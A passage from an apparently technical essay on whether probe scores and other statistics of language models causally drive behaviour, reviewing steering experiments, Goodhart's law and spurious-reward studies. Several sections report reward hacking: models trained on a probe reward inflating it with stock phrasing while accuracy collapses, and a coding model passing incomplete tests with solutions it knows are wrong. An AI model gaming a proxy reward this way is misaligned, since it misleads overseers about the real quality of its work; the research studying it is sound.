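| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the strongest direction changed behaviour, cutting the switching rate from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts its causal relevance and that its statistical significance doesn't, since the direction in the 1.5-billion-parameter model had scored well above its shuffled-label threshold. Three models are weak evidence for this. The interval for the smallest model includes a fall of 4.8 points, so its direction may have had just as large an effect. The Llama interval does exclude a fall that large, although the ablation software made that model repeat itself in 13% of episodes. The control was also indirect, because they compared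 the 7-billion-parameter model's result with a failed direction in another model and not with random directions in the same one. A direction in Qwen2.5-14B passed at 0.720, but they did not ablate it.

Xun's probes, which scored at least 0.990 and had almost no effect, rule out any simple rule that more accurate probes steer better. Part of the reason may lie in how researchers fit them. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared ordinary least squares, which minimises prediction error alone, with ridge regression, which also penalises large weights. They split the activations into directions that vary independently of one another. On each of these, a probe fitted to $n$ examples puts the weight

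$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get a very large weight from a tiny covariance.

Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the low-variance direction, whether or not the network uses it. With a ridge penalty of $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01. The difference also matters when training on the probe's score, because under least squares a shift of 0.1 in the low-variance direction raises the score as much as a shift of 2 in the other.

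Emneby and colleagues tested whether a predictive statistic also drives behaviour in Llama-2-7B, using probes for the birth years of named people. They copied the activation's component along a probe's direction from one person's name into the run for another, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. The least-squares probe fitted its data best, but intervening along its direction left an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best ridge probe reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained only on the results of interventions reduced it to 6.4. Increasing the ridge penalty made the interventions more accurate up to a point, then less accurate.

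Testing the Llama probes on new examples would have exposed the problem, because the least-squares probe did worse on them than the ridge probe. The same test would not have exposed it in a toy transformer, where the least-squares probe predicted new data about ten times better than the best ridge probe, but steering along it still had almost no effect. The ridge penalty is also a limited remedy. Emneby and colleagues chose its strength by looking at intervention results, and their theory covers regression, while many probes, including Xun's, are logistic classifiers.

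Steering along a probe's direction can therefore show no effect even when another direction for the same property has a strong one. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared several directions of equal length for suppressing tool use, all at the same layer of a 70-billion-parameter model. A linear probe separated the two relevant states with an AUROC of 1.000, but steering along it left average tool use at 1.235. Steering along the difference between the two states' average activations reduced it to 0.235, and a random direction left it at 1.680. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that restricting probes to directions with large downstream effects improved steering while largely preserving detection. However, a better direction may not always exist. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) tested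 probes, differences in average activations and directly optimised vectors in a tiny model trained on number puzzles, and none consistently improved its reasoning.

Low probe accuracy doesn't rule out a causal role. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing some middle-layer activations changed the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from activations that no longer affected the answer.

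### Why a steering result can mislead

A probe may detect something other than what its label suggests. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined written reasoning at the points where a model was about to name a candidate answer it would not finally choose. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe fitted to the next candidate identified it 96.6% of the time. A probe fitted to the final answer was correct 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. An accurate answer probe may therefore be detecting the next word, and steering along the probe's direction might change that word without changing the model's conclusion. The pattern isn't general, because the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate with a different model, task and type of probe. Han and colleagues also tried steering, but their setup failed its own check and they drew no causal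 conclusion from it.

A steering experiment can miss a real effect if the push is too small or the measured behaviour is already at its minimum or maximum. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found no ordered response to steering at doses of up to 8.6% of the activations' typical length. One of its models never answered the relevant questions truthfully before steering, so the experiment could detect only an increase in truthful answers. An average can also hide effects that cancel. A push that makes "yes" more likely on every question helps where "yes" is true and hurts where it is false, so overall accuracy may not change.

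An intervention's effect may also depend on its location in the model. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model's residual stream represented going along with a user differently from agreeing on the facts, but adding a vector there could not change one without changing the other. The paper limits this finding to the residual stream because other work suggests that editing individual attention heads, the parallel units of the attention component, might separate the two.

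Copying activation values, like adding large steering vectors, can put activations into states the model never produces naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when every copied value is ordinary. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it lies about 1.41 from the centre. The three common intervention methods measured in the paper each moved activations further from the natural distribution than ordinary variation does.

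A small artificial circuit shows how an intervention can produce a false positive by creating a state that no natural input produces. The circuit classifies an input as A when its score is positive. Adding the average difference between A's activations and B's to the activations of two B inputs made the circuit classify both as A. For one of them, the score became positive only because the edit activated a unit that is inactive on every natural input. An experimenter who saw only the classifications would think she had found how the circuit normally recognises A. When another layer was added to the circuit, the same edit produced A in some contexts and a third class, C, in others.

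Departing from the natural distribution doesn't always matter, since the change may have no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues don't claim that findings from the three methods are wrong, and they admit they have no reliable way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in other contexts. For a steering experiment, that means trying a range of steering strengths and giving most weight to effects that appear while the activations still look natural.

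### Choosing outputs and editing them

Researchers can also test a statistic on a model's written reasoning, without touching its weights or activations. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, did this for ten models that reason at length before answering. They measured the length of the reasoning, the share spent reviewing earlier steps, and the failed-step fraction, which is the share of steps in branches the model abandoned. Among responses to the same question, shorter reasoning and less review usually went with higher accuracy, and a lower failed-step fraction went with higher accuracy for every model in both mathematics and science.

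To test for causation, researchers sampled 64 responses to each problem and kept the one that scored best on a given measure. On 30 competition problems, choosing by failed-step fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over choosing at random, and it did better overall than choosing by length or review. They call this causal evidence because they intervened on the selection rule. It is causal evidence that the rule affects accuracy, and anyone deploying the model could use the rule to get better answers. But selecting a response doesn't change its reasoning, so the test can't show that abandoned branches make reasoning worse.

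Suppose half of a model's responses start from a sound idea. These are right 90% of the time and abandon few branches, while the others are right 10% of the time and abandon many. Choosing a response with few abandoned branches raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, even if deleting the abandoned branches from the other responses would not change their accuracy. Selection uses the association $P(Y \mid S)$, where $Y$ is correctness and $S$ is the number of abandoned branches. It gives no estimate of $P(Y \mid do(S))$, the probability of a correct answer when an intervention sets that number.

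Feng and colleagues' other experiment did change the reasoning. They took 80 incorrect responses from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT oss 120B, cut each one off at the end of a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They compared these continuations with ones the model wrote after they had deleted the branch or replaced it with a short summary.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch summarised | Branch deleted |
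|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT oss 120B, first | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT oss 120B, last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Deleting a branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The model wrote a new continuation in every condition, so a second chance at the problem can't explain the difference, and this is much better evidence that the failed branch itself does harm. But it applies only to responses that had ended in a wrong answer. In a successful response, an abandoned branch may have given the model useful information. Deletion also changes more than the failed-step fraction, since it shortens the text and removes any mistakes in the branch. The summaries help a little in separating these effects. For DeepSeek R1, they worked nearly as well as deletion, which suggests that most of the harm came from the details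 of the failed attempt and not from the record of having failed.

Reinforcement learning on a statistic involves a good deal of selection, because it makes higher-scoring responses more probable. In an idealised case, training only reweights the responses the model already gives, so that a response $r$ with probability $p(r)$ gets a new probability

$$p'(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{\eta S(r)}.$$

For a small $\eta$, the expected value of Y then changes by about $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(S, Y)$. If S and Y are positively correlated across the model's existing responses, Y improves at first even if changing S within a response would not affect Y. Steering along S could therefore have no effect at any point in training. Real weight updates also change which responses the model can produce, and the improvement may stop or reverse if S and Y are no longer positively correlated in the new responses.

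## What happened when a probe of correctness became the reward?

Yeung and Ramaswamy rewarded a model for scoring highly on a probe that predicted accuracy well, although steering along the probe's direction had no visible effect. Accuracy barely rose, then collapsed. The exact figures deserve little weight because the study was a course project on one small model, with a single training run for each design. But they could check every answer exactly, and they repeated the steering test after training, which makes it possible to examine whether training changed the direction's effect.

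### A good predictor with no visible effect

The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters. In the task, Countdown, it gets three or four integers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each integer exactly once and equals the target. A program called the verifier gives 1 for a correct expression, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 for anything else. Yeung and Ramaswamy started from a copy that someone else had fine-tuned on worked examples. Training it for 100 steps on the verifier's score raised its accuracy on a small test set from 28.6% to 53.5%.

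They then fitted a linear probe to this verifier-trained model's layer-16 activations at the token that closes the written reasoning, just before the answer. On 406 held-out problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.980, compared with 0.562 for a probe fitted at random positions in the reasoning. Using the first probe to pick the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only where the score passed 0.98, about a third of the time, it was right 99.2% of the time.

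For the steering test, they stopped 97 responses at the end of the reasoning, pushed the layer-16 activation along the probe's direction, and had the model continue to an answer. Without a push, 57.7% of the answers were right. At the three strengths they tried, accuracy was 56.7%, 59.8% and 51.5% when they pushed along the probe's direction, compared with 63.9%, 57.7% and 54.6% when they pushed along a random one. They concluded that the probe's direction was causally inert. With so few responses, each difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, so the test rules out a large effect but not a moderate one.

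### Training on the score

Yeung and Ramaswamy next used the probe's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the only reward, and kept the verifier only to record accuracy. Run A started from the verifier-trained model, whose responses had supplied the probe's training data. Run B started from the earlier copy of the model, which had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

| Step | Run A: probe score | Run A: accuracy | Run B: probe score | Run B: accuracy |
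|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

In run A, accuracy rose by one point in the first 20 steps and later fell, mostly between steps 40 and 60, while the probe's score rose from 0.69 to 0.95. Run B lost more than a third of its accuracy in the first 20 steps. Its probe was trained on a different model's activations, and its scores were too high from the start, averaging 0.471 when accuracy was 0.298.

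Of the seven premises listed earlier, the first holds here, because training moved S as intended. The second, that S still measures what it measured before, fails. The score averages 0.991 when only a third of the answers are right, so it no longer estimates the probability of being right. The probe might still rank right answers above wrong ones, which could be checked by labelling the trained model's responses independently and computing the AUROC again. *Drop the Act* (2026) reports this check after using a probe in training to reduce the reasoning a model writes once it has already settled on an answer. The average amount of such reasoning fell, and a frozen copy of the probe still separated responses with and without it perfectly, at an AUROC of 1.000. This is good evidence that the behaviour changed and that the probe still measured it, at least on the one coding benchmark and 8-billion-parameter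 model for which the paper reports the check.

Prasad and colleagues used probe rewards to make a model better at correcting its own false statements, so rewarding a probe doesn't have to cause collapse.

### What the score was tracking

Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the collapse to style. They counted seven kinds of stock phrasing in each response, such as "step by step", numbered steps and words of verification. The count correlated with correctness at 0.32 in the verifier-trained model, but at 0.025 in the final model of run B. The average count had risen from 2.00 to 4.32, and the share of responses with at least three of the markers had risen from 15.1% to 100%. Accuracy on this set of 8,000 responses was 7.7%, compared with 60.7% for the verifier-trained model.

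One problem was to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46. The verifier-trained model reasoned briefly and gave a correct answer, 97 − 46 + 11. The run B model wrote that it would analyse the problem step by step, then gave (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

The fall in the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correlation needs variation, and little remains once every response has three or more markers and nearly every answer is wrong. The rise in markers alongside the fall in accuracy is stronger evidence. The published figures also imply that, in the verifier-trained model, responses with three or more markers were right about 67% of the time and the others about 60%. A gap that small gives a correlation of only about 0.06, so most of the original 0.32 probably came from differences among responses with fewer than three markers. Training pushed the count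 well past the range where it had been a useful predictor of correctness.

Even so, the markers may not be what raised the score. Nobody tested this by adding or removing markers in a fixed piece of reasoning and running the probe again. The marker counts also cover only run B, so they shouldn't be combined with run A's fall from 0.57 to 0.32 as if both came from the same model. In run A, the final model wrote many answers per response, which Yeung and Ramaswamy treat as a second way of raising the probe's score. But they report in their appendix that, in a separate set of runs, the software that sampled responses during training stopped at the first answer. If the probe-reward runs used the same setting, extra answers never appeared in training and can't have earned any reward.

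### How the reward reaches the weights

Yeung and Ramaswamy sum up their results by saying that a probe is safer the less "gradient access" the model in training has to it. The mathematics of the reward gives a different picture. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes the response $y$, and let $S_\theta(y)$ be the probe's score when it reads that model's activations on $y$. Training on the score aims to raise

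$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,S_\theta(y).$$

The weights appear twice, so the product rule gives two terms. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla J = E\big[S_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + E\big[\nabla S_\theta(y)\big].$$

The first term makes high-scoring responses more probable. The second goes through the measurement and changes the activations that a given response produces, so that the same text scores higher. Standard reinforcement learning computes only the first term, because it treats the reward as a fixed number attached to each response. The algorithm in the Countdown study works this way. It takes each response's reward, subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same problem, and scales the gradient of the response's log-probability by the result.

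None of the designs passed a gradient through the probe. They differed in how much the probe's score determined which responses training reinforced, which describes the difference better than "gradient access" does.

This affects the causal interpretation. With only the first term at work, S rises mainly because the model writes different text. The text produces the activations and the activations produce the score, so behaviour drives the statistic. A permanently frozen scoring model, like the one Prasad and colleagues used, rules out any other route. In the Countdown study, the scoring copy took on the latest weights at the start of each round, so the measurement could drift. If primes mark the values after training, the total change splits exactly into two parts:

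$$\Delta \bar S = \sum_y \big(\pi'(y) - \pi(y)\big)\,S(y) + \sum_y \pi'(y)\,\big(S'(y) - S(y)\big).$$

Suppose a model writes two kinds of response equally often, one scoring 0.9 and the other 0.3, for an average of 0.6. Training raises the share of the first kind to 90%, and both scores drift up by 0.05. The average rises by 0.29 to 0.89, with 0.24 of the rise due to the change in the mix of responses and 0.05 due to drift. Scoring the final responses with the original model would separate the two parts, but Yeung and Ramaswamy report only the total. Drift was probably the smaller part, because the update did not directly optimise for it. If drift raises the scores of all responses to a problem equally, it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score.

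The position of the probe matters too. It reads the activation where the reasoning ends, so the score is already settled when the model starts to write its answer. Split the response into reasoning $r$ and answer $a$, so that $\log\pi(y) = \log\pi(r) + \log\pi(a\mid r)$. The answer's share of the expected gradient is

$$E_r\Big[S(r)\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid r)\Big] = E_r\big[S(r)\,\nabla 1\big] = 0,$$

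because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to one. The reward therefore put no systematic pressure on how the model turns finished reasoning into an answer, right or wrong. Accuracy must have fallen because the reasoning got worse, or because updates aimed at the reasoning also damaged the answering step through shared weights. One could tell these apart by giving the trained model's reasoning to the original model and letting it write the answer.

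### Combining the probe with the verifier

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried to keep using the probe in training without letting it dominate the reward. In one design, they multiplied the verifier's score by the probe's score to get the reward. A wrong answer then receives at most 0.1, however high its probe score, and a correct answer receives a reward equal to its probe score.

After 100 steps from the same starting copy, the accuracy of the model's first answers was 61.1%, against 58.3% for training on the verifier alone, and there was no collapse. The difference of 2.8 points isn't statistically significant when each problem counts once (p ≈ 0.18), and Yeung and Ramaswamy don't claim an improvement. The run shows that the verifier's cap prevented the failure of runs A and B, but it gives no evidence that the probe contributed anything. Even with the cap, a right answer with a probe score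 of 0.05 earns less than a readable wrong answer with a score of 1. Among right answers, the reward still favours whatever style the probe scores highly.

In another design, training used the verifier's scores on only the four responses out of every eight that the probe ranked highest. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, again not significantly. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as selection without a gradient signal from the probe, but discarding a response removes its contribution to the update, so training doesn't discourage wrong responses that the probe discards. The average number of answers per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which they interpret as the model learning to commit early. An average below one also means that some responses contained no answer.

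They recommend a third use, which they programmed but didn't test. The verifier supplies the reward, and the algorithm subtracts the probe's average score on the *other* responses to the problem instead of the usual average. Subtracting a number $b$ that doesn't depend on the response doesn't change the average update, because $E[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)] = 0$ by the same argument as above. It can only change how noisy the updates are. This use is safe because the score no longer influences what the model learns, but for the same reason it provides no evidence about whether S affects Y.

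### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen when someone optimises a measure $M$ in place of a goal $G$.

The *regressional* form needs nothing more than noise. If $M$ is $G$ plus random error, then choosing cases with a high $M$ selects partly for the goal and partly for the error. When both are normally distributed,

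$$E[G \mid M=m] = E[G] + \big(m - E[M]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

With equal variances, raising $M$ by 2 still raises $G$, but only by 1 on average. Errors with much heavier tails than the goal can do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the measure and the goal can then be negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

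In the *extremal* form, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for.

The *causal* form arises when someone tries to advance a goal by changing a measure that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. Two school tests may correlate because both depend on general test-taking skill, and coaching that skill weakens the correlation. In the simplest case, a teacher alters the grades, which raises the measure without affecting learning.

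The *adversarial* form involves another agent with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the four forms to language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large reward model, a network trained to predict which response people prefer, stand in for people, and trained smaller networks to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the imitations, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed

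$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. This peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then declines. Regressional error of the normal kind can't produce a peak, since in the formula above $G$ always rises with $M$. They attributed the decline mainly to the extremal form.

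The same reasoning applies to the Countdown study. The original model's highest-scoring responses were almost all correct, and picking the highest-scoring of 16 improved accuracy by 12 points. If training had only shifted probability toward high-scoring responses that the model already gave fairly often, accuracy should have risen. It fell, so the model must have moved to responses that were rare or absent when Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted the probe. This is the extremal form, and the marker counts in run B are consistent with it.

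The causal form is probably present as well. If stock phrasing accompanied good reasoning but did not cause it, adding more stock phrasing would raise the score without changing accuracy. That would explain why accuracy failed to improve, but not why it fell by 25 points in run A. The model must also have lost something useful, perhaps because stock phrasing replaced reasoning steps that had helped it find the answer.

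The study gives no evidence of the adversarial form. Training can make high-scoring text more probable even if the half-billion-parameter model has no representation of the probe. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, describe something closer to it in a 14-billion-parameter coding model that they rewarded for passing an incomplete set of tests. The pass rate on those tests reached 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete set peaked at 0.49 and fell to 0.12. They also tracked the model's explanations of a fixed set of solutions that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete set. The share of explanations acknowledging that the solution was wrong rose from 11% at step 40 to 74% at step 200.

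A rise followed by a fall isn't inevitable. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score equal to true quality plus a constant is wrong everywhere but ranks every response correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Other scores do harm from the start, as in run B. Wahi also argues that distance from the starting model doesn't by itself predict the damage, and the Countdown runs support this. Run B had lost 11 points of accuracy at a KL divergence of 0.15, whereas run A had lost only 4 at 0.23.

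### Did the probe's direction become causal?

After run A, Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the steering test on the trained model and found that the probe's direction now raised accuracy by 8.3 points relative to a random direction. They concluded that optimisation had turned an inert direction into a partly causal one. As a control, they steered the same model along a second direction that also predicted correctness but that training hadn't targeted, and found no such effect. The accuracies at a steering strength of 1, where the effect was largest, were as follows.

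| Model and direction | No push | Push along direction | Random push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before run A, probe direction | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.577 | +0.02 |
| After run A, probe direction | 0.237 | 0.253 | 0.170 | +0.08 |
| After run A, second direction | 0.278 | 0.242 | 0.258 | −0.02 |

Pushing along the probe's direction raised accuracy from 0.237 to 0.253, which is one or two responses out of about 100. A random push lowered accuracy to 0.170, and that drop accounts for about four fifths of the gap between the two pushes. The comparison is reliable only if the random result is stable, but in the control experiment, on the same model at the same strength, a random push gave 0.258, and compared with that figure the probe's direction has no effect.

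The sampling error is also large. Treating the two groups as independent samples of 97, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.253\times0.747}{97}+\frac{0.170\times0.830}{97}} \approx 0.058,$$

so the effect is 0.083 with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to +0.20. Both groups started from the same pieces of reasoning, and a paired analysis could be more precise. If the outcomes correlated at 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.041 and the effect would sit right at the edge of significance. But Yeung and Ramaswamy tried three strengths, and this was the largest of the three differences. At double the strength, the probe's direction did worse than the random one by 5 points.

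They call the result significant in a looser sense, because it lies outside a "null band" from −0.07 to +0.02, which is just the range of the three differences measured before run A. Each of those had a standard error of about 0.07, so a difference of 0.08 would have been unremarkable even before run A. The claim that the direction *became* causal depends on the change between the two tests, which is 0.062 with a standard error of about 0.09. The evidence for a contrast with the second direction is also weak, with a difference of 0.098 and a standard error of about 0.085.

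Training may have given the direction some influence, but this experiment can't show it. The experiment would have needed about 400 responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points. It would also have needed many random directions and more than one training run.

### Creating a causal link on purpose

Training can make a statistic causal. In the earlier example with output $y = h_1 + k h_2$ and statistic $S = h_2$, $S$ has no effect on $y$ while $k$ is 0 and becomes a cause if training changes $k$ to 1. Following the gradient of $S$ would not change $k$, because $S$ doesn't depend on $k$, so something else has to change it.

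Interchange intervention training is a method for doing so deliberately. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores their sum in a particular hidden unit, and then adds the third. To test this, an experimenter runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, copies the unit's value, and puts it into a run on 1, 3 and 5. If the hypothesis is right, the unit now holds 9 instead of 4, and the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. Any other output means the hypothesis fails in that case.

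In training, the experimenter makes 14 the correct answer for the altered run and adjusts the weights until the network gives it. In the two-part network above, suppose the original run has $h_1 = 2$, the copied value is $h_2 = 5$, and the target is their sum, 7. The squared error is

$$(2 + 5k - 7)^2 = 25(k-1)^2.$$

The gradient at $k = 0$ is −50, so training raises $k$ until it reaches 1. The error depends on how the output responds when S changes and the rest of the run stays the same, which rewarding a high S never tests.

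Atticus Geiger and colleagues proved in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022) that if this error reaches zero, interventions on the network have the effects that the intended causal model predicts. On three tasks involving images, navigation instructions and logical inference, their networks matched the intended structure better than networks trained with additional tasks or data. A network can give every answer correctly and still fail when the experimenter swaps its internal values, so measuring accuracy can't replace this test.

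Geiger (2023), in *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models*, distinguishes using interventions to find out how a network works from using them during training to make it work in a chosen way. After such training, a successful test describes the network that training produced, and the hidden unit may have had nothing to do with the sum beforehand.

Reward training can also leave a model with directions that affect its behaviour. When Beigi and colleagues ablated three directions related to how their coding model assessed its solutions and the tests, the share of solutions that passed only the incomplete tests fell by 26 points. Ablating random directions produced a smaller fall, and accuracy on a separate coding measure hardly changed (0.61 to 0.59). This result is much stronger than the Countdown one, although the ablation also made the model fail the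 incomplete tests more often. But they computed the directions from a checkpoint at step 200, late in training, so the result doesn't show whether the same directions affected the starting model's behaviour. Ablation could hardly test that, because the starting model seldom produced such solutions.

Even if the effect in run A were real, it would not explain why accuracy fell by 25 points there while the score rose, because a push along the probe's direction would raise accuracy. In that case, something else must have lowered accuracy by more than any gain from the new link.

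## Could the improvement come from the training rather than from the statistic?

Accuracy fell in the Countdown study, so there was no improvement to explain. When accuracy does rise, crediting the statistic requires the fourth premise, that Y would not have moved in the same way under otherwise identical training that did not target S. Experiments with rewards that measure nothing show that this premise can fail badly.

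### Rewarding at random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, on rewards they assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. In the first version of the paper, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 from rewarding only the answer's format.

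If a researcher had rewarded this model for a probe score and its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 25 points, about 21 of those points would have appeared without the probe. The gain would therefore look like stronger evidence for the probe than it was.

The effect depends heavily on the model and the test. Random rewards often did nothing for Llama3 and OLMo2, two other families of open models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, the Qwen gains largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic task, and argued that their effect depends on how well a model handles a task before training.

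Shao and colleagues explain the gains through the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several responses to the same problem. It gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With random rewards, the advantages average zero for every kind of response, so the basic policy gradient has no preferred direction. But GRPO also clips its updates. Once a token's probability has risen by a fraction $\varepsilon$, usually 0.2, the algorithm stops pushing it up, so the largest rewarded increase is

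$$\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} = \varepsilon\,\pi_{\text{old}}.$$

Clipping lets a token with probability 0.5 gain up to 0.1, but a token with probability 0.01 only 0.002. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens habits the model already has. In Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is writing solutions as Python code without running it. The share of responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and these responses were correct 60.9% of the time, more often than the others.

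More frequent code use can't explain the whole improvement, though. If code use had risen to 100%, and responses without code had never been right, the switch would have added 0.35 × 60.9, or 21.3 points. If responses without code were right 30% of the time, it would have added only 11. The rest of the 21.4-point gain must come from higher accuracy among responses with code, among those without it, or both.

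### Clipping, memory or strength?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the clipping explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards, several times with clipping and several times without. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with clipping could get worse, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

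The paper also includes a calculation in which the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Over many steps, a consistent bias adds up, while independent random pushes largely cancel. A bias one seventeenth the size of a typical random push would match the accumulated effect of those pushes after about 17², or 289, steps.

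In the same runs, the entropy of the model's outputs fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The model therefore became more certain with clipping, although nobody had rewarded certainty. Accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds, so this model can become more accurate without becoming more certain. A researcher who saw accuracy and certainty rise together could not infer that one had caused the other.

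Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model, did not improve as the 7-billion-parameter one had. The larger model's accuracy also fluctuated without meaningful improvement when they trained it on harder problems from past AIME competitions. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and a Llama model fine-tuned on the output of a reasoning model, did improve early in training on those harder problems. Their explanation is that a strong model already puts most of its probability on correct responses, so concentrating that probability further helps, while a weak model, or any model on hard enough problems, may concentrate it on wrong ones.

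Their mathematical model of this idea doesn't get that far. Suppose $n$ of a group of $G$ responses are correct. They define the damage done by random rewards as the total advantage that correct responses lose compared with accurate rewards, and show that it averages

$$E[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

The total advantage under accurate rewards is also $n(G-n)/G$, so on average random rewards destroy the entire signal, for strong and weak models alike, and leave no push toward correct answers. The variance of the damage is a quarter of the same expression. With 16 responses, the variance is 1 when half are correct and 0.44 when 14 are. The lower variance may explain why accuracy is steadier in stronger models, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise.

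Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose that the Qwen models' training data included problems from the MATH-500 test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

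Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved accuracy, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that the MATH-500 gains come from memorisation rather than mathematical strength. But the new problems were long calculations with awkward decimals, so they differed from MATH-500 in kind as well as in being unfamiliar. A model might benefit from random rewards on unfamiliar word problems and still gain nothing on these. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to identify the layers through which such training triggers recall. However, it treats any question that the model gets right only after training as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to explain.

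Chen and colleagues object that the fine-tuned Llama model also improved, while the smaller Qwen model, which may also have seen the test, did not. The Qwen result shows that contamination isn't enough to produce a gain. The Llama result is less useful, because they report contamination on MATH-500 in both the base model and the model that taught it. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open, since the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The choice between these explanations hardly matters for judging a statistic, because in all of them accuracy rises even though the reward contains no information about the answers.

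### Rewarding certainty

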